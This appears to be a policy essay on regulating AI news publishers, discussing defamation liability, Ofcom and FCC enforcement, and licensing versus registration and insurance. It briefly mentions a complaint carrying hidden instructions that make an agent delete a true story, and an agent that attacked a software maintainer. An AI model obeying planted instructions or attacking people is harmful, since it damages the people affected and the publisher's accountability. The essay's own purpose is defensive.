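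Much of this argument does not apply to AI publishers. Tone accepts that a newspaper can review every sentence before it appears, and an AI publisher can do the same if it publishes no more than its staff can review. A chatbot developer cannot predict what millions of users will ask, but an AI publisher's operator decides how many stories to run and on what subjects. An operator that publishes 500 items a day and reads only ten has chosen not to review the rest.

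The mushroom hunters could also have checked a second book. Councillor Reeve never chose to rely on the AI station, and her own scepticism cannot protect her because her neighbours may still believe the story. A warning that AI can make mistakes gives readers some reason for caution, but it does little to protect the person in the story.

*AI and Liability* argues that a company that would be liable for its human writers' mistakes should not escape liability by replacing them with software, and that an AI service that cannot survive on those terms should close. This argument is persuasive when applied to a large company that wants to save on wages, but less so when applied to a volunteer who runs the only news site in a small town, which may otherwise have no local news.

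Negligence is the better rule for AI publishers, provided courts set a high standard of care. An operator that released a damaging claim about a private citizen without any delay or check should count as negligent unless it can show that holding the story would have done more harm. This rule would leave room for urgent flood warnings and protect a careful volunteer. It would also put most of the cost on operators that publish more than they can check.

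### Whether an AI's sentence counts as an ad lib

NBC won the case over Jolson's joke about the hotel because it had approved a script and had good reason to expect Jolson to follow it. An AI publisher has no script, and its operator knows that every item will be new and that some will be wrong. This weakens the comparison an operator might make between Jolson's joke and an unforeseen false sentence from its agent.

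The operator might also argue that the model belongs to the developer, much as Jolson worked for the advertising agency. But the agency rented NBC's studio and ran the show itself, whereas the operator rents the model for a publication that the operator runs. The model is legally nobody's employee, but it does the job of a staff presenter, and Kephart would have held NBC liable for a staff presenter's remark.

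In Britain, a defence in the Defamation Act 1996 can protect the broadcaster of a live programme if it had "no effective control" over the person who made the statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory broadcast. The defence was written for cases like a studio guest who suddenly accuses someone of a crime.

The defence would not cover an article that an agent writes and stores, because the article is not a live programme. An AI presenter speaking live is a closer case, and its operator could argue that nobody controls which sentence a model produces next. But the operator writes the presenter's instructions, can switch it off and can usually delay the broadcast. A court would probably call that effective control. Even if it did not, an operator that could easily have delayed the broadcast but didn't would struggle to show reasonable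 care.

The defence makes most sense for what a live caller says. If someone phones an AI presenter to request a song and then calls a local doctor a drug dealer, a 40-second delay gives software time to catch the accusation but not to check whether it is true. An operator that limited calls to music requests and cut obvious accusations would have a good case in Britain, and in states such as Wyoming, where the law protects a careful station from liability for what outsiders say on air.

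That protection would probably end if the presenter repeated the accusation from its notes an hour later, because the station would then be making the accusation itself and someone would have had time to check it. The operator should therefore delete callers' claims about other people from those notes as soon as each call ends.

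## Complaints, penalties and whether AI publishers should need a licence

Few victims of a false report sue, and a viewer who believed a misleading documentary has usually suffered no loss that a court could value. Both can complain to a broadcasting regulator without hiring a lawyer. The regulator can then order a correction, fine the station or, in the worst cases, close it.

### From complaint to penalty in Britain

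Under Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards for television and radio* (2017), anyone can complain about a licensed station, though Ofcom prefers people to try the station's own complaints procedure first. The case then goes through four stages:

1. Ofcom decides whether the complaint raises a serious enough issue. It may ask for the recording, which the station must send within five working days. Ofcom aims to finish this assessment within 15 working days.
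2. If Ofcom sees a possible breach, it tells the station which rules are involved. The station has ten working days to reply.
3. Ofcom sends the station a preliminary view and allows ten more working days for an answer.
4. A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision, and Ofcom publishes it. Ofcom aims to complete investigations within 50 working days.

Most breaches lead only to the published finding, but Ofcom can also penalise serious or repeated ones after offering the station a hearing. Ofcom's *Procedures for handling content standards and licensing investigations and sanctions* lists the possible penalties. Ofcom can forbid a repeat of the programme, or order the station to broadcast a correction or a statement of the findings at a time Ofcom chooses. It can fine most commercial licensees up to £250,000 or 5% of their qualifying revenue, whichever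 is greater. It can also shorten or suspend some licences, and revoke most of them. Before revoking a licence, Ofcom usually tells the holder what to put right and by when. But if it decides the owner is no longer "fit and proper", it may allow only a few hours for a reply.

Ofcom fined Salaam BCR, a community radio station, for playing a recorded 38-minute speech twice in one afternoon in October 2023. It found that the recording contained antisemitic hate speech. The station had the whole recording before broadcasting it, so it could have listened first. Ofcom announced the fine in its *Decision* (2025), 21 months after the broadcast.

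The BBC received a milder penalty for the documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, which BBC2 showed at 9 p.m. on 17 February 2025. The film did not disclose that its 13-year-old narrator's father was a deputy agriculture minister in Gaza's Hamas-run government. Wilkins (2025) reported in *BBC's Panorama documentary "Gaza"* that HOYO Films, the independent company that made the film, knew about the father and had not told the BBC.

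The BBC holds no licence, so Ofcom follows a separate procedure in which complaints normally go to the BBC first. On 14 July the BBC published a review of its Gaza documentary that found a breach of its own accuracy guidelines, and Ofcom opened an investigation the same day. Ofcom had 20 complaints that had already been through the BBC's process (Ofcom, 2025). On 17 October it found a serious breach of the rule that factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. It ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of the findings on BBC2 at 9 p.m. on 17 November, according to Ofcom's *Decision* (2025), posted in December. Ofcom had not sanctioned the BBC since 2009 (BBC News, *BBC Gaza documentary a 'serious' breach of rules, Ofcom says*).

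HOYO's silence did not excuse the BBC. Wilkins explains that Ofcom considered the BBC editorially responsible and thought it should have managed the risk more actively, given how hard it was to verify information in Gaza. An AI publisher can mislead people by omission in the same way. If its agent quotes a "local resident" who is also a candidate's brother, every sentence may still match its source, so the checker would pass the story. Only an editor who asked who the resident was would find the problem.

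Ofcom's procedure is fair to the broadcaster but slow. The statement came out exactly nine months after the film. In that time, an AI station releasing 120 news stories a day would release about 33,000 more.

### Swearing, nudity and fair notice in America

The FCC spent most of a decade trying to punish broadcasters for a few seconds of live television. Until 2004 it generally tolerated a single swear word. Under its 2001 guidance, an important factor was whether a programme "dwells on or repeats at length" the offensive material. In March 2004, the FCC ruled on a remark by the singer Bono at the Golden Globe Awards and announced that one swear word could be enough to break its indecency rules. It then applied the stricter policy to programmes that had already aired.

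| Programme | What went out | How it went out | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard Music Awards, Fox, 2002 and 2003 | Cher and Nicole Richie swore | Live and unscripted | None, but the FCC found both broadcasts indecent | Findings overturned, 2012 |
| *NYPD Blue*, ABC, 2003 | A woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds | In an episode of a drama series | $27,500 for each of 45 stations | Overturned, 2012 |
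| Super Bowl halftime show, CBS, February 2004 | Janet Jackson's breast for nine-sixteenths of a second | Live, with a delay on the sound only | $550,000 | Overturned, 2011 |

Fox first challenged the change of policy itself. The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in 2009 because the agency had acknowledged the change and given rational reasons for it. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), the court ruled for Fox and ABC because the FCC had announced the stricter policy only after their programmes aired, which meant they had lacked fair notice. The government argued that Fox had no grievance because it had paid no fine, but the court disagreed. The FCC could count its findings against Fox when setting later fines, and the findings could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers.

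CBS had delayed the sound of the halftime show by five seconds in case somebody swore, but had not delayed the pictures, according to vLex's *CBS Corp. v. FCC*. The FCC argued that its tolerance of brief lapses had only ever covered words. In *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reviewed nearly 30 years of decisions and found that the FCC had treated words and images alike, and had therefore fined CBS under a new policy without admitting it was new.

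An earlier opinion in the same case had also held that the FCC could not make CBS strictly liable for the actions of Jackson and Justin Timberlake, who were independent contractors (Husbands, 2008, *3rd Circuit Rejects FCC's Fleeting Images Policy*). The Supreme Court set that opinion aside in 2009, so it is not a reliable precedent for an operator that wants to deny responsibility for its model's output.

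CBS designed its broadcast delay to catch only the kind of problem it expected. An operator who checks an agent's articles but not its pictures, headlines or phone alerts would make the same mistake.

The cases also show the risk of writing vague rules for AI publishers. A ban on "harmful AI content" would give operators no better notice than the FCC gave ABC. An AI checker would still give a verdict under such a rule, so a confident verdict does not show that the rule is clear. A better test is to have five people separately apply the rule to the same 50 old items. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

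An operator should also date each rule and keep the old versions. If an item was published before the rule it breaks was written, the operator should correct the item but not count it as an offence. This matters because, as the Fox ruling shows, a finding without a fine can still make the next penalty heavier.

### A complaints procedure for an AI publisher

Ofcom recently extended its enforcement procedure to written articles. Its *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards* (2026), in force since 2 July, covers the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts. Ofcom can ask the BBC for a copy of an article within five working days, and expects a record of any significant changes. If the BBC substantially rewrites an article or reposts it on social media, Ofcom may restart the complaints period from that date. The underlying code was still a proposal in the summer. Podcasting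 Today's *Ofcom proposes new rules for BBC online content* (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 27 August, with final decisions due later in the year.

An AI publisher could use the same steps with shorter deadlines.

| Step | BBC articles | Suggested for an AI publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Last date for complaining | 30 working days after posting | None while the item is online |
| Withdrawing a dangerous item | No fixed deadline | One hour |
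| First reply | 10 working days | One working day |
| Second look, by someone new | 20 working days, or 35 if complex | Five working days |
| Copy and record of changes | Five working days after Ofcom asks | With the first reply |
| Outside decision | 15 working days to assess, then 50 to investigate | 10 working days |

None of this works if nobody reads the complaints. Every web page and every hour of audio should give an address or phone number that reaches a person. Once a month, somebody outside the company should send a test complaint and time the reply. The agent should not handle complaints itself, because it could answer them without anyone at the company learning of the problem. Someone could also hide instructions in a complaint to make the agent delete a true story.

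At a small station, a person can do this. The illustrative station described earlier lets through about 219 mistaken news stories a year. If one in ten draws a complaint, and ten groundless complaints arrive for each valid one, the editor has fewer than five complaints a week to read.

The one-hour deadline should apply to items that could put someone in danger or that accuse a private citizen of something serious. If the story turns out to be true, the station can restore it, and readers have lost little. The same rule would be dangerous for stories about people in power, because a mayor who had taken a bribe could get a true report taken down on the eve of an election just by sending an email. Such a story should stay up with a note that it is disputed, and the editor should check the sources before doing anything else that day.

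### Corrections that reach the same audience

Ofcom had the statement about the Gaza film aired in the film's own time slot, but after nine months many of the original viewers were probably watching something else. An AI station can reach more of its original viewers by correcting errors within a day.

Repeating a correction also helps. Suppose half of a radio station's regular listeners tune in to the 7 a.m. bulletin on any given morning. If the station reads a correction once, it reaches half of the regulars who heard the mistake. Three mornings would bring that to about 88%, and five to about 97%. This assumes that regulars tune in at random, and someone who was only passing through town will never hear the correction. The false report about Councillor Reeve went out at seven, eight and nine, so the correction should go out at all three times.

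On a website, the correction belongs at the top of the original article. Readers who received a phone alert about the story should get an alert about the correction too. Under its *Procedures for the consideration of sanctions for BBC breaches of content standards* (2026), Ofcom can choose the wording and location of a BBC correction and require a link to its finding. A small operator can voluntarily link each correction to a short account of what went wrong.

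The operator also has to deal with copies. If other sites take its stories automatically, their contracts should require them to apply corrections within an hour, and the operator's software should send each correction to all of them. The operator should also delete the false claim from the agent's notes. It can't correct some copies, such as screenshots and other companies' AI summaries, but it can give the victim a signed statement to show anyone who has seen a copy, and ask search companies to read the corrected page again.

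The correction should be short and specific, for example: "On 3 March we said that police had charged Councillor Anna Reeve with fraud. This was false. She faces no charge." A person should write or approve it, because an agent that confused two people once could confuse them again.

### When repeated breaches should end the service

For Ofcom, a repeated breach includes a second breach of the same rule, similar conduct after an earlier finding, or breaches of several different rules. An AI operator needs a rule it can apply without much argument, for example:

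1. After one serious breach, the agent stops writing that kind of story until someone has found the cause and tested a remedy.
2. After a second breach with the same cause within 12 months, a person approves every story of that kind for three months.
3. After a third, the whole service closes until an outside reviewer agrees that it can restart.

Under this rule, the illustrative station with 500 items a day would have to close within about two months if all its breaches of serious rules had the same cause, because it releases about 18 such items a year. At 50 items a day, the same agent and checker would release fewer than two a year. To keep the station open, the operator would have to find the causes or publish less.

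An operator might describe each cause so narrowly that no two breaches ever match, so the outside reviewer should decide which breaches share a cause. But the owner can also abolish its own rule on the day it applies, so how far the promise can be trusted depends on what the owner would lose by breaking it.

### What a station has to lose

The owner of a radio station cannot easily replace a lost licence. Suppose a licence is worth $2 million and the owner thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it this year. The owner could justify spending up to $100,000 to remove that risk. An AI news site might cost $500 to relaunch under a new name, with the same model and the same instructions, so a 5% chance of closure would justify spending only $25.

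Large fines do not solve this problem if the company that owes them has no assets, because the owner can let it go bankrupt and start another.

However, a publisher without a licence can have other things to lose. A site that has spent ten years building its name, search ranking and advertisers would lose them all by starting again. The BBC has no licence either, as Ofcom's *Procedures for handling complaints, investigations and sanctions* (2016) notes, but it is too well known to reappear under another name. The problem is mainly new or anonymous AI publishers, which can reach a large audience before they have a reputation to protect.

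### The case for a licence

If AI publishers needed a licence, the public would know who runs them. This would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer attacked by an agent whose operator was at first anonymous.

Licensing would also let a regulator keep out people who had shown they could not be trusted. In 2010 two British companies with the same directors and compliance team held four television licences between them. Ofcom told them it was minded to revoke all four because serious and repeated breaches suggested they were not fit to hold any. Ofcom could deal with the companies as one operation because it looked at who controlled them. A regulator that licensed AI publishers could use the same method to recognise a banned operator behind a new company.

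Finally, a licence would give the operator something to lose. Publishing without one would itself be an offence, so the regulator could act against a relaunched site before it did more harm.

### Scarcity and permission to speak

In the United States, the usual justification for broadcast licences is that frequencies are scarce, which does not apply to websites. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made stations cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. It reasoned that many more people wanted to broadcast "than there are frequencies to allocate", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. When the government gives one person a frequency, it excludes everyone else from it, so it may ask the holder to serve them too.

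A new website can open without displacing an existing one. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a law against indecent material online. It found that the internet, unlike broadcast frequencies, was not scarce, and gave online speech full First Amendment protection. The old reasoning has critics even in broadcasting. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* records Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's view in the 2012 Fox case that the court should reconsider its main ruling on indecency, partly because technology had changed.

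Attention is now the scarce resource, and AI publishers can use up a great deal of it, but the government does not allocate attention as it does broadcast frequencies. A reader who ignores an AI site can open another, whereas a person without a frequency could not lawfully broadcast at all.

A slightly better argument comes from the court's 1978 ruling on indecency, which relied on broadcasting's presence in every home and on how easily children could hear it. An AI station that plays all day through a kitchen speaker is much closer to radio than to a website. That might justify rules about swearing at times when children are likely to be listening, but hardly requiring a licence to report on the council.

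The scarcity of broadcast frequencies matters less in Britain, which also licenses television channels delivered by satellite or over the internet. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters but does not mention newspapers. A British licence for AI television channels would therefore fit existing law, while one for AI-written text would be a new kind of press control.

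The older objection to licences is that people would need an official's permission before publishing. England let its system of press licensing lapse in 1695. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the US Supreme Court struck down a Georgia city's ordinance requiring the city manager's permission to hand out pamphlets. If AI publishers needed licences, a volunteer who wanted to start an AI news site during a flood might not get one in time.

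American courts would probably also reject a law that closed a publisher for repeated breaches. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down a newspaper for regularly printing scandalous and defamatory material. Victims could sue over what the paper had printed, but the state could not suppress future issues. The three-step closure rule is therefore safer in the United States as a voluntary commitment than as a law.

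### Licences as political leverage

An official can put pressure on a licensee without revoking its licence, as a recent American case shows. In October 2024 a conservative law firm, the Center for American Rights, complained that CBS had distorted the news in a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, then vice-president and a presidential candidate. On 16 January 2025 the FCC's enforcement staff rejected the complaint as insufficient. President Trump took office four days later and made Brendan Carr chairman, and the FCC reopened the case. By 3 February, CBS had handed over the full transcript and video, which the FCC published, saying this would serve the public interest. The Congressional Research Service reported that the case was still open that December.

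Meanwhile, CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to transfer its licences in a merger with the film company Skydance. In July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over the same interview. The FCC approved the merger about three weeks later, after Skydance promised, among other things, to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Carr welcomed the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented and accused Paramount of giving in to the administration.

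In September 2025, after the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days. Carr's stated reason was that stations have a duty to serve the public interest. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who disliked Kimmel's remarks, compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat. The dispute with ABC continued into 2026 with the early review of eight station licences, and a judge blocked that review in November.

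Seven former FCC chairs and commissioners petitioned the agency in November 2025 to repeal its news distortion policy. Carr refused, saying he would continue to hold broadcasters to their public-interest obligations. His argument has some force, because broadcasters accept those obligations in exchange for their licences, but the FCC's procedures make it hard to tell ordinary enforcement from pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the status of most complaints is not public, so a station may not know for years whether it is in trouble. Ofcom publishes a list of the programmes it is investigating, normally decides within months and gives its reasons.

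Licensing AI publishers would create the same opportunities to pressure a much larger number of small operators. Most of them could not pay lawyers to fight an early review as ABC did.

### Alternatives to a licence

Other measures could provide some of what a licence provides, without giving an official the power to refuse.

| Measure | What it adds | How an operator could avoid it | Main danger |
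|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A regulator knows the service exists and can apply basic rules | Operate from abroad and never notify | The rules grow until they resemble a licence |
| Registration | A name and address for complaints and lawsuits | Register a front person | Powerful people can find and punish their critics |
| Compulsory insurance | Money for victims | Publish uninsured | Insurers refuse to cover risky subjects |
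| Duties on hosts | A way to act when the operator ignores a court | Move to a host abroad | Hosts remove lawful material to avoid trouble |
| Duties on developers | A ban that follows the operator to a new name | Run an openly released model | A few companies decide who can publish |

Britain already requires video-on-demand providers to notify Ofcom before they start, but they do not need permission or a frequency. They must then follow rules on matters such as incitement to hatred, protecting children and product placement. Ofcom can fine providers that break these rules, and can restrict or suspend a service in serious cases. The duties fall on whoever has editorial responsibility for the catalogue, so they would suit an AI publisher fairly well, although the basic rules do not require accuracy.

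Registration is simpler, because the operator only has to identify itself. The EU already requires commercial websites to give their name, address and email. But a public register would endanger someone who uses an AI agent to publish court records about a violent local gang. An independent registry could instead publish only a registration number, forward complaints to the operator, and disclose the operator's name only when a court orders it to. American law may not allow even this to be compulsory, since the Supreme Court has protected anonymous pamphlets.

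Insurance does the most to stop operators from restarting under new names, because a clean claims history is valuable and a new company doesn't have one. Insurers would ask who controls the company and charge more if that person had a history of claims. They could also reward precautions with lower premiums. The station in the damages example would cause $200,000 of harm a year without a delay and $20,000 with one. If every victim claimed under strict liability and the insurer added 25% for its own costs, the premium would be $250,000 without a delay and $25,000 with one. The station would then install the $60,000 delay before it had harmed anybody. If only a quarter of victims claimed, the delay would reduce the premium by about $56,000, slightly less than it costs, so the insurer would have to make the delay a condition of the policy.

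Hosts and developers are useful mainly as a last resort. A developer knows who pays for each account, so it could refuse a banned operator that came back under another name. But it should do this only after a court has heard the operator and made a finding against it. Otherwise a politician could silence a site by pressuring one or two companies, without any of the procedures that protected ABC.

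A licence would harm freedom more than it would improve safety, at least for text. Sealed registration and insurance together would provide most of the same protection, and a country that could not make them compulsory could offer publishers an incentive to adopt them. California already limits the libel damages a news publication must pay if it prints a correction, about as prominently as the original, within three weeks of a demand. A legislature could offer AI publishers a similar limit if they registered, carried insurance and met the deadlines for complaints. An operator that stayed anonymous and uninsured could still publish, but would face full damages if a victim found it.
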